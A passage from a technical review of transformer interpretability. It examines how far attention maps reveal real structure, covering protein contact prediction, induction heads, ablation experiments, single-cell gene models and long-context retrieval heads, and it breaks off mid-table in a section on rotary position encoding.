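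In step 3, a dot stands for a sum over that index. For a protein with 100 residues, the symmetric map sums to 200. If row i sums to 4 and column j to 3, the correction is 4 × 3 / 200 = 0.06, and only weight above 0.06 counts as evidence of a contact. The correction therefore reduces the vertical stripes that attention sinks produce.

Rao and colleagues fitted the regression on 20 proteins with known structures and left the language model unchanged. A penalty on the size of the coefficients pushed most of them to zero, leaving 102 heads with nonzero coefficients. They tested the result on 14,842 other proteins, looking only at pairs at least 24 positions apart. For a protein of length L, 41.1% of the L most probable pairs were real contacts, as were 66.1% of the top L/5.

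The established method, Gremlin, collects and aligns related sequences for each protein and fits a statistical model to them. It reached 39.3% and 62.8% with the best alignments available. When Gremlin was limited to the sequences used to train ESM-1b, these figures fell to 31.3% and 55.5%.

The regression could supply little of this structure itself. It applies the same coefficients to every pair and sees neither the amino acids nor the neighbouring pairs, so it can't learn typical protein shapes. Rao and colleagues also reduced what it could learn:

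| How the heads were combined | Precision, top L |
|---|---|
| Regression fitted on 20 proteins | 41.1% |
| Regression fitted on 20 proteins, with Gremlin's predictions in place of structures | 39.9% |
| Regression fitted on one protein | 39.2% |
| Plain average of the ten heads with the largest coefficients | 38.5% |
| The single head with the largest coefficient | 29.3% |

When the regression is fitted on one protein, the result depends heavily on which protein is used. Over 100 repetitions, the mean was 35.6% with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. As a control, the same regression was fitted on 20 proteins using a six-layer model from the same family and reached only 13.2%, so the fitting doesn't produce accurate contacts when the maps lack information about them.

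### Familiar proteins and renamed amino acids

High precision might also come from testing on proteins that resemble the training data. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, averaged ten heads of a newer model, ESM-2, chosen using ten proteins. An average of this kind performed as well as a fitted regression when each had 50 labelled proteins available, which supports the view that the heads themselves hold the contacts. On 29 proteins whose structures appeared after the model's training data and which had no close relative in a large sequence database, the ten-head average had a precision of 45.9% among the top L/2 pairs, 30 to 36 points below the figures on an older benchmark. This drop is an upper limit on the effect of resemblance to the training data, because the new proteins may also be harder to predict.

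The signal almost disappeared in the two causal protein models that Thorstenson tested. The larger model's best head reached 19.3% on the older benchmark, compared with 67.8% for ESM-2. The causal mask may not be the reason, because these models also differ from ESM-2 in other ways.

Accurate contact predictions don't show how a model computes them. Classical methods such as Gremlin infer contacts from how residues at two positions vary together, and many researchers assumed that protein language models do something equivalent. *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (Batra and Keluskar, 2026) tested this by renaming the amino acids consistently, so that every A might become a W and every W a K. This preserves the statistical links between positions, and the classical method returned exactly the same contacts. ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its original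 top contacts, compared with 65.5% when the renaming only exchanged chemically similar amino acids.

Those figures come from changing residues and observing the effect on the model's predictions. ESM-2's contact predictor, which, like Rao's, is a regression on attention maps, gave the same result, with overlaps of 2.8% and 79.3%. So the maps depend on which amino acids are present as well as on the pattern of covariation.

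One objection is that renamed proteins are nonsense to a model trained only on natural ones. Batra and Keluskar reply that the model's measured surprise levelled off after six letters had changed, while the overlap kept falling. This answers only part of the objection, because a model could have learned in training how particular amino acids vary together and stored that knowledge under their usual names. The experiment rules out a general calculation that ignores the names, but it doesn't rule out learned covariation. The result for MSA Transformer, which kept 14.7% of its contacts, is harder to explain this way, because that model receives the aligned sequences as input and could compute the covariation from them.

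### Recoverable structure and used structure

All these comparisons show that structure can be recovered from attention maps with the right method, but not that the model uses it for a given output. A head whose value vectors are all zero could match the annotation perfectly and still contribute nothing. Likewise, a classifier that recognises composers from attention maps of music doesn't show that the model uses the information the classifier relies on.

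Vig and colleagues call their protein analysis "purely associative". Clark and colleagues likewise say they wanted to learn what information BERT had acquired, and they consider a grammatical head an important finding even if the model doesn't always use it.

Some evidence that models use protein contacts comes from the categorical Jacobian, the older method that Thorstenson compared with attention. It replaces each residue with each of the 19 alternatives and measures how the model's predictions change at every other position. For ESM-2 on the older benchmark, 73.3% of the long-range pairs with the strongest effects were contacts, so the model's predictions do depend on residues in contact. The method changes the input, not the heads, so it doesn't establish that this dependence runs through the heads whose maps show the contacts.

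Many proteins contain the same segment twice, often with some residues changed by evolution. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) hid one residue in one copy and had two models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill it in. Both models were right at least 99% of the time when the copies were identical and about 79% of the time when they differed.

They then looked for the parts of the model that matter for this task. For each protein, they made a second version in which the visible copy had different residues. They ran both versions and, in the run on the original, replaced the activations of selected parts with those from the altered version. If L is the average log probability of the correct residue, the share of performance that a group of parts preserves is

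$$F=\frac{L_{\text{group kept}}-L_{\text{all replaced}}}{L_{\text{none replaced}}-L_{\text{all replaced}}}$$

About 17% of ESM-3's attention heads and feed-forward networks were enough to preserve 85% of its performance on imperfect repeats. Of the 1,152 heads, 149 appeared consistently in this group. Of these, 99 attended at fixed offsets, 43 attended preferentially to particular amino acids, and seven were induction heads. ESM-3 can attend in both directions, so its induction heads attend from the hidden residue to the matching position in the other copy. Their maps show two short diagonals, one for each direction. These heads, in the middle layers, were the first whose output raised the probability of the correct residue.

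Here the map agrees with a known repeat, and the heads belong to a group whose activity the prediction depends on. However, the replacement test applies to the whole group, so it doesn't measure how much each induction head contributes. Pomerants and colleagues also studied only cases that the models got right.

### Seasonal cycles in forecasts

Time series offer a simpler record, because people already know that electricity use follows the day and shop sales follow the week. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) describes a forecasting model designed to make its attention weights readable. In an ordinary transformer, each head has its own values, so an average of the heads' weights doesn't describe what the layer gathers. The Temporal Fusion Transformer gives all heads the same values V:

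$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h\,(V W_V)=\bar A\,V W_V$$

Averaging the H heads' results is then the same as applying one averaged map Ā, so Ā shows exactly how much of each moment's value the layer uses.

When the paper averages these weights over many forecasts, the cycles appear as peaks. The models of hourly electricity use and motorway traffic, which take the past week as input, attend most to times one or more whole days earlier. The model of daily shop sales shows a weaker weekly pattern, and the model of stock-market volatility shows none.

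These patterns match what a forecaster would expect. But as with the A B A B sequence, only a series with a different period would show whether the model detects the cycle or always attends 24 hours back. The attention weights also apply to vectors that already include information from earlier time steps, added by a recurrent network, and a gated connection lets information bypass the attention layer. The map could therefore have a daily peak even if the forecast depended mostly on the recurrent network.

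The paper's main check on attention replaces the map with a trained matrix that is the same for every input, then measures the increase in forecasting error. This tests whether adapting the weights to each input helps, but not whether the daily peaks help, because the fixed matrix can also learn to put weight 24 hours back.

### Gene regulation in single-cell models

The clearest negative case comes from models of gene activity. Geneformer and scGPT learn from measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells. Each gene is a token, so attention maps link genes to each other, and researchers have interpreted strong links as signs that one gene regulates another. Kendiukhov (2026) tested this interpretation in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*.

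The attention maps reflected some known biological structure. Kendiukhov scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true pair has a higher weight than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. In Geneformer, attention in the first layer scored 0.64 against known protein interactions. A late layer scored 0.75 against a database of known regulatory links.

A harder test used experiments that suppress one gene in cells and record which other genes change. If attention captures regulation, the genes it links most strongly to the suppressed gene should be the ones that respond. For 280 suppressed genes in a line of leukaemia cells, Geneformer's attention scored 0.704, compared with 0.703 for the correlation between genes' activity in ordinary cells.

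The responding gene's average activity, how much that activity varies, and how often the gene goes undetected all scored higher than either, between 0.81 and 0.88. These baselines contain no information about which gene the experimenters suppressed. They work because some genes are more likely to show a change whatever happens to the cell. A score of 0.70 for attention therefore isn't evidence of regulation, just as 70% accuracy on nouns that modify nouns wasn't evidence of grammar.

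A weak predictor can still improve a strong one, so Kendiukhov also combined attention with the gene properties. The three gene properties together scored 0.895 on 559,720 pairs of genes, and adding attention lowered the score by 0.0004. Kendiukhov then compared responding genes only with others of similar activity and variability. Attention's score fell to 0.609, and it again added nothing to the gene properties.

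The result held in a second cell type, from the retina. Attention scored higher than correlation there (0.747 to 0.658), but variability alone scored 0.866, and adding attention to the combined gene properties raised the score by only 0.0001. Attention had beaten correlation because it was a better stand-in for those properties.

Kendiukhov also removed heads from Geneformer. Removing the 50 heads that best matched the regulatory database lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. This evidence is weaker than the comparison with baselines. The starting score of 0.704 is the one for the attention weights in layer 13. If Kendiukhov scored the altered models in the same way, changes to later layers couldn't have affected the result, which would explain why removing all the heads in layer 14 left the score exactly the same. Such a score also wouldn't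 measure whether Geneformer's own predictions got worse.

The perturbation results are for Geneformer. For scGPT, Kendiukhov mainly compared attention with databases of regulatory links, and scGPT scored close to chance when all cells were pooled. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the study has no positive control, meaning a case where the same tests recover known regulation.

Kendiukhov suggests that knowledge of regulation may lie elsewhere in these models, for example in the residual stream. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) split the residual streams of both models into features. Many features matched known biological pathways, but only 6.2% of the perturbations tested produced a specific response. The models may have learned little about regulation. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) cites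 three benchmarks in which such models did not consistently beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of perturbing genes.

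## Experiments with repeated sequences

Natural sentences and proteins contain many regularities at once, so an attention head can match known structure for unrelated reasons. Researchers can avoid this problem by constructing the input themselves. To study repetition, they usually draw a few dozen tokens at random from the model's vocabulary and feed the model that sequence twice in a row.

### Random tokens, repeated once

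Suppose a model reading a novel predicts "Dursley" after "Mrs", and one of its heads attends from "Mrs" to an earlier "Dursley". The model may be copying the name from the earlier passage, but it may also have memorised the book in training. The attention map could look the same in both cases. When a sequence of random tokens is repeated, the model can predict the second copy only from the first, because grammar, meaning and memorised text don't help.

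The drop in loss from the first copy to the second measures how much a model gains from the repetition. If a program picks 50 tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the best possible average loss on the first copy is ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats. On the second copy, a model that only favoured tokens already in the input could reach ln 50, or 3.9 nats. A model must also use the order of those tokens to get close to zero.

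The table uses the sequence R K T M R K T M. For each token in the second copy, it lists where three kinds of attention head attend, with positions in brackets.

| Attending token | Previous-token head | Head that matches identical tokens | Induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (5) | M (4) | R (1) | K (2) |
| K (6) | R (5) | K (2) | T (3) |
| T (7) | K (6) | T (3) | M (4) |
| M (8) | T (7) | M (4) | R (5) |
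| **Steps back** | **1** | **4** | **3** |

At the second K, the induction head attends to T, which followed K the first time and is about to follow it again. When text repeats every P tokens, an induction head therefore produces an induction stripe at offset P − 1, while a head that matches identical tokens produces a stripe at offset P. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) presented a 65-word passage to GPT-2 three times and found induction stripes. Two heads in layer 6 of 12 attended 64 words back. During the third presentation they also attended 129 words back, one less than two periods.

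On R K T M R K T M, a head that attends to the token after the current token's previous occurrence would produce a stripe at offset 3, but so would a head that always attends three steps back. As in the A B A B example, a longer repeated unit would distinguish them. The first copy would too, because only the head that goes by position would attend from M to R there. Such a clean check is rarely possible in natural text, because changing the distance between two phrases also changes the words around them.

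### How two heads find the next token

In the sequence R K T M R K T M, a model can predict what comes after the second K by finding the token that followed the first. An attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions, and in the first layer the vector for T holds no information about the K before it. No head in that layer can therefore look for the token that followed K. Elhage and colleagues found that small models do this with two heads in different layers.

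1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from T at position 3 to K at position 2. It writes the identity of K into the residual stream at position 3, which now holds both "T" and "preceded by K".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the K at position 6 and a key from the "preceded by K" at position 3. The two match, so the score is high.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies T from position 3 to position 6, which raises the probability that T comes next.

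The induction head's attention map shows the link from position 6 to position 3, but not that this link depends on an earlier head. A researcher has to disable the earlier head to see that dependence. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment in a model with 127 million parameters. Disabling the model's two previous-token heads reduced one induction head's average attention weight on the expected token from 0.70 to 0.01.

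A different circuit can produce the same stripe. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al.) describes evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position signals to its token vectors. An earlier head attends from the second K to the first and copies the first K's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there, which puts a stripe at offset P − 1 in its attention map.

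Fittschen and colleagues also worked out how a previous-token head finds the previous position. Their model uses rotary position embeddings, which treat a query or key as a set of two-number pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The head's queries and keys were almost the same for every token, because they came mostly from a constant vector that the first layer's feed-forward network writes everywhere. The score then depends only on the number of steps back, Δ:

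$$s(\Delta)=\sum_{p=1}^{32}A_p\cos(\theta_p\Delta-\varphi_p)$$

Here θ is the rotation speed of pair p, A is its strength and φ is the angle by which the key leads the query. The fast pairs make the score peak at one step back. The slow pairs subtract a similar amount across short distances, which pushes the scores for other offsets below zero. The head's average weight on the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.08 without the fast pairs, and to 0.75 without the slow pairs.

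### The prefix-matching score

The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head shows the induction stripe. Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated them four times after a start token. The score is the average weight that tokens give to the tokens that followed their own earlier occurrences. For a sequence of P tokens repeated once, it is

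$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}A_{P+i,\;i+1}$$

For R K T M R K T M, the score is the average of the four weights in the induction column of the table: from position 5 to 2, 6 to 3, 7 to 4 and 8 to 5. If they were 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, the score would be 0.8. In experiments by Fittschen and colleagues with 128 tokens repeated once, heads in an untrained model scored about 0.006. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) report scores as high as 0.98 for some heads in Llama-3-8B in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*.

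No natural cutoff separates induction heads from other heads. Fittschen and colleagues call a head an induction head if it scores above 0.3, as about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B do. Others select the same top percentage of heads in every model, which would label some heads as induction heads even in an untrained model.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also requires an induction head to copy, meaning that its output raises the probability of the token it attends to. Many later studies don't test this second condition. The prefix-matching score describes the QK circuit, while copying depends on the OV circuit. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. An attention map would not distinguish these heads from induction heads, although their output lowers the probability of the token they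 attend to.

### When induction heads appear in training

Because the score takes little compute, Olsson and colleagues could follow every head through training. They studied 34 models at Anthropic, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They also measured how well each model used its context, which they called in-context learning, by how much lower its loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th.

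Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same period, when the loss curve also had a bump. Models with one layer developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

The models' predictions changed as expected if they were copying, including in their mistakes. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

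Two changes can coincide without one causing the other. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models may have learned at this time to combine heads across layers in general, which would allow induction and other mechanisms too. To test the link, they changed the architecture so that each key mixes in the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own α, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The key for T then contains information about K without a previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is much better evidence than the timing alone, because the experimenters changed the one thing that induction heads need.

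They also ablated heads in the small models, removing each head's output in turn and measuring the effect. They held the attention maps of later heads fixed, so that removing a head changed only the information it passed on. In attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with feed-forward networks, the ablations confirmed that induction heads contribute. But such a network may combine the outputs of several heads, so removing one head at a time doesn't reliably measure each head's contribution.

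Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the larger models and only 14 or 15 training snapshots. Their claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in these models rested on timing and on resemblance to the small models. They rated this evidence as medium and correlational.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which is narrower than better prediction late in a text. Crosbie and Shutova tested whether induction heads matter for this ability in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the prompt gives letter sequences such as X H X H the label "Foo" and sequences such as Z E W F the label "Bar", and the model has to label a new sequence. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession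 is "Bar". No test pair repeats an example's combination of categories and words, so copying the label of an identical pair isn't enough.

Crosbie and Shutova took the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each head's output with its average output on ordinary text. As a control, they did the same to random heads in the same layers. In a third version, they left the high-scoring heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would score 50%.

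| Task | Unchanged | 3% of heads with highest scores replaced | Only their induction links blocked | 3% random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 52.9% | 58.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Word categories | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

On the letter tasks, blocking only the attention links that form the induction pattern caused most of the performance loss seen when the heads were replaced entirely. The model therefore depended on attention that a map would show. On the word-category tasks, blocking those links caused a smaller share of the loss, so the heads must also contribute through other links there.

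Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that effects attributed to induction heads in ablations like these come from function vector heads. The output of a function vector head represents the task itself, such as "give the capital of this country". To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model ten examples with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer defined a task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

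One study compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by each measure did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5 to 15% in the others. But in most models, the function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing heads with high induction scores can therefore also remove some function vector heads.

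To separate the effects of induction heads and function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy on 19 language tasks about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads reduced it much more. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

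The ranking reversed when they used Olsson's measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the difference between early and late tokens more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict comes from using one name for two abilities. Crosbie and Shutova's letter tasks also depend more on matching patterns than do tasks that draw on a model's knowledge of language. But Crosbie and Shutova didn't exclude function vector heads from removal, and blocking the induction links doesn't fully rule out a role for those heads, since they might collect information through the same links.

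Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and that these scores fell as the heads' function vector scores rose. They saw no heads change from function vector to induction, and speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

### Differences between training runs

Where and when induction heads form depends partly on chance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes, with ten different random starting points for each size. Each model read a repeated string of numbers ending in 8 and had to predict the next token, 9. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters could do this by the end of training. Some of the smaller models never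 learned it, and the rest learned it at widely varying times.

In each successful run, the probability of the correct token jumped between two consecutive saved versions of the model. In the run that Baherwani and colleagues illustrate, one head's map changed from nearly uniform to a previous-token pattern over the same interval, and another's changed to a copying pattern. They then ran the version from just before the jump with attention maps from the version just after it. Transplanting the maps of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier version could evidently already use the information and lacked only the right attention maps.

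This is unusually direct but limited evidence that the weights in an attention map matter. The researchers selected the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, and the two versions were close together in training. Numbers also make a less clean test than random tokens, because a model can learn from ordinary text that 9 follows 8.

Fittschen and colleagues tested whether a circuit can still work without the vocabulary it formed with. They trained models on up to 100 million words of English, German or Turkish, then discarded the tokenizer, token vectors and output layer and trained the rest on new English text. After 10 million words of that text, the best model first trained on English had a perplexity 45% lower than a model trained from scratch. The reduction was 35% for German and 37% for Turkish, so most of the benefit did not come from knowledge of English.

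The induction circuit explains most of this head start. Three runs that began from the same random network, but with different token vectors and data order, ended with no induction heads in common, whereas runs that began from the English-trained network formed them in nearly the same places each time. Fittschen and colleagues then copied parts of the English-trained network into an otherwise random one and trained the resulting network on 30 million words.

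| Parts copied | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| First layer and six random heads from the circuit's layers | 37% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer, both previous-token heads and all four induction heads | 79% |
| The same six heads without the first layer | 15% |

The heads depend on the first layer because it supplies the constant vector that the previous-token heads use. The previous-token heads contribute more than the induction heads, which suggests that they are harder for a model to learn, or at least that the other parts depend on them. An induction stripe may stand out in an attention map, but it depends on components that are less noticeable.

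Fittschen and colleagues also built the circuit by hand, using measurements from the trained network but none of its weights. This gave the full benefit, with a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the trained network and 88.4 from scratch. It is therefore unlikely that the copied heads helped only because they carried knowledge of language. The advantage shrank to less than 1% after 300 million words, because a model trained from scratch soon forms its own induction heads.

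### Partial matches

When a random sequence without duplicate tokens is repeated, each token in the second copy has one exact earlier match and one obvious successor. In natural text, the current word may have occurred many times, followed by different words, and the word before it may match in only some of those cases. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied how a head should weigh such evidence.

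They trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which the probability of each token depends on the k tokens before it. The models had to infer those probabilities from the sequence itself. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can compare the last k tokens with the k tokens before every earlier candidate. Each candidate gets an attention weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{r\in M}\beta_r\Big)$$

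where M is the set of places at which the two contexts agree, and β sets the importance of a match at each place. The model's prediction adds up the weights on each candidate token.

Suppose k = 2 and both values of β are 2. A candidate with two matching tokens has an unnormalized weight of e⁴, or about 55, one with a single match has about 7, and one with none has 1. If the input has one full match followed by T, five single matches each followed by M, and 20 candidates with no match, T receives 49% of the attention weight and M receives 33%. If both values of β are 5, T receives 97%. The head therefore combines evidence from long and short matches, and larger values of β favor longer matches more strongly.

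The trained models showed the attention patterns this theory predicts. The theory also fits Oskin's finding in Mistral-7B that the weight on a possible continuation rises with the number of matching tokens before it, although that model learned from natural text and may work differently. So a faint stripe might come from a head dividing its weight among several reasonable candidates.

The theory also suggests that the attention sink helps with prediction, in addition to switching the head off. In these models, attention weight on the beginning-of-sequence token adds the same small amount to the probability of every possible next token, so a continuation that hasn't occurred yet still gets some probability.

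### Repeated passages and repetitive output

Vaidya and colleagues compared GPT-2 with 100 people on repeated passages from spoken stories. The participants saw one word every 0.4 seconds and occasionally had to guess the next. On one passage, the correlation between the model's accuracy on individual words and theirs fell from 0.87 on the first presentation to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little with each repetition, while GPT-2 was almost perfect after seeing the passage once.

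Induction attention appeared sharply in layer 6, so Vaidya and colleagues changed the attention scores there to favour recent words. They fitted the strength of this bias to people's answers on one passage and tested it on the others. GPT-2's accuracy on repeated text moved closer to people's, while its accuracy on the first presentation changed little. This supports the view that attention in layer 6 helps GPT-2 recall the passage. But the bias weakened all attention to distant words, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the induction stripe.

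Models also produce unwanted repetition. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written texts and always chose the most probable next token. The output became repetitive in 82% of cases. For texts that led to a lasting loop, Mahaut and Franzon made a second prompt containing only the looped passage, written out twice. Both prompts produced exactly the same words, so they could compare how the model produced them in each case.

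The model was confident of the loop from the start after the natural prompt, but after the artificial prompt its confidence began low and rose with repetition. Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how far each head's output favoured the next token of the loop over the most likely alternative. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, two heads favoured the loop in both conditions, but after the natural prompt they reached full strength only once the text had repeated twice. A third head favoured the loop only after the natural prompt, and a fourth only after the artificial one.

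Something else may start the natural loop, and copying heads may then help maintain it. The evidence is indirect, because Mahaut and Franzon estimated which tokens the heads' outputs make more likely without removing the heads. Even so, an induction stripe in the attention map of a looping text doesn't establish that induction started the loop.

### From random tokens to ordinary text

A high prefix-matching score shows that a head can find the successor of a repeated token even when the two tokens are otherwise unrelated. An attention map of natural text can't establish this. But the test removes everything else a head might respond to, so it can't show what the head mostly does in natural text.

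A head's prefix-matching score does not predict everything the head does. Olsson and colleagues found a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that scored 0.85 and also attended from a sentence to the corresponding words of its translation. Another, with a score of 0.94, handled lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number is a label that depends on the categories of the two words. It gave about 65% of its attention weight on these problems to the labels of earlier lines with the same categories. Other heads match on rhyme or meaning.

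Even in small models, exact matching doesn't explain everything an induction head does. In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones. The previous-token head kept 99% of its effect on the loss when it attended exactly one step back. The induction head kept about 65% when it attended to the first token and to exact single-token matches. Adding two-token matches preserved another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the effect unexplained.

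Context can also stop a model from copying. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, gave 12 language models the unfinished sentence "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or". If an earlier sentence mentioned one programme in France or Spain and another in Germany or France, the larger models usually completed the list with "France". If the earlier text only listed the countries and named France twice, they avoided repeating it. People responded similarly, repeating the country 72% of the time in the first case and 28% in the second. Boguraev and colleagues found that how much the models' induction heads attended to the earlier country depended on whether the context made the repetition meaningful. Both versions contain an earlier "France" to copy, so a head's copying score on random tokens couldn't predict the difference.

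A head that has the ability may rarely use it in ordinary prose, where Oskin's census found that the classic induction target received very little of the attention weight. A low score isn't conclusive either, because what the distant-reading heads in that census copied often depended on scene or person, and a random sequence has neither.

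## Experiments on reading across long distances

Tests with repeated sequences usually cover a few hundred tokens at most. In practice, people often ask a model about something that appeared tens of thousands of tokens earlier. To test retrieval over such distances, researchers plant a short fact (the needle) at a chosen depth in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and then ask the model for it. They know where the fact is, so they can check which heads attend to it.

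### Scoring and removing retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used planted facts to search for heads that copy from far back. One planted sentence named eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. The facts had nothing to do with the surrounding text, and Wu and colleagues checked that the models couldn't answer from memory. They counted a head as copying a token if its largest weight fell on a token inside the planted sentence and the model produced that same token next. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence that it copied:

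$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here k is the set of tokens in the planted sentence, and g_h is the set that head h copied. A head that copies 9 out of 10 tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, planting the sentence at ten depths in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head.

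In the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen models tested, only 3 to 6% of attention heads qualified as retrieval heads, and 45 to 73% never copied a planted token. Further training hardly changed which heads qualified. Head scores in a base model had a correlation above 0.8 with those in its chat or long-context version.

Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on planted facts below 50%. Removing 50 random heads did much less damage. With only the strongest heads gone, the models tended to leave out part of the fact. With more heads removed, they made up fluent but wrong answers. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. In these cases, the attention map did show that the model had failed to find the fact.

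### Later tests of retrieval heads

The main result has held up in newer models, although the size of the effect varies. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, planted random five-character passphrases in passages from old books. Removing 87 retrieval heads from OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy from 100% to zero, while removing 87 other heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 58 retrieval heads lowered accuracy only to 58%, so other heads must have been able to find the passphrase too.

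When the evidence is a picture, retrieval heads can't be identified by whether they copy it. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead added up the attention from the question's tokens to the evidence, then subtracted the same sum for a run in which the question was just "N/A". The subtraction removes attention that the evidence attracts regardless of the question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the top heads lowered the score on one set of long documents from 48.2% to 5.7%, and on a set of slides from 71.2% to 8.9%. Removing random heads also lowered the scores, to 32.2% and 52.6%, so only the gap between removing top heads and removing random ones counts as evidence that the top heads are special.

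Two further controls strengthen that evidence. Removing random heads from the same layers did less damage than removing the retrieval heads. Li and colleagues also kept the retrieval heads but blocked only their attention from the question and answer to the evidence in the text. This again hurt retrieval substantially, which suggests that the links visible in an attention map mattered.

It is less clear which heads belong on the list. Bayram scored heads by where they attended just before the answer, and again by where they attended while the model wrote it. The two lists shared only 22% of their heads for Qwen2.5 and 47% for OLMo-2. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that a score based on copying can miss heads that find a passage by its meaning, for example when the model paraphrases it. The list also changes with input length. Between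 60% and 76% of the top heads that Li and colleagues found at 8,000 tokens were still among the top heads at 128,000.

The active heads even change from one word to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that about 13 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B copied at a typical step, but 238 did so at some point. Removing the heads that were copying at each step lowered accuracy more than removing the same average number from a fixed list. That comparison favours the changing set, because Lin and colleagues chose its heads by looking at the token the model was about to produce. It still suggests that a short fixed list leaves out heads that matter for particular words.

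### How rotary encoding adds position to the score

Whether a head can find a distant fact depends partly on how position enters the attention score. Most open language models, including the one Fittschen and colleagues studied, now use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, show that this makes the dot product depend on the distance between the two tokens rather than their positions in the text. Each pair contributes a wave that rises and falls with that distance. According to the general formula in *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026), the content of the query and key sets each wave's strength and starting point. Each head in Mistral-7B has 64 pairs, of which the fastest completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every five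 million.

Suppose a head has only two pairs of dimensions, which rotate by 1 and 0.0001 radians per token, and the query and key are both (1, 0) in each pair before rotation. Each pair then contributes the cosine of an angle, which is its rotation per token times the distance in tokens between the query and key.

| Steps back | Fast pair | Slow pair |
|---|---|---|
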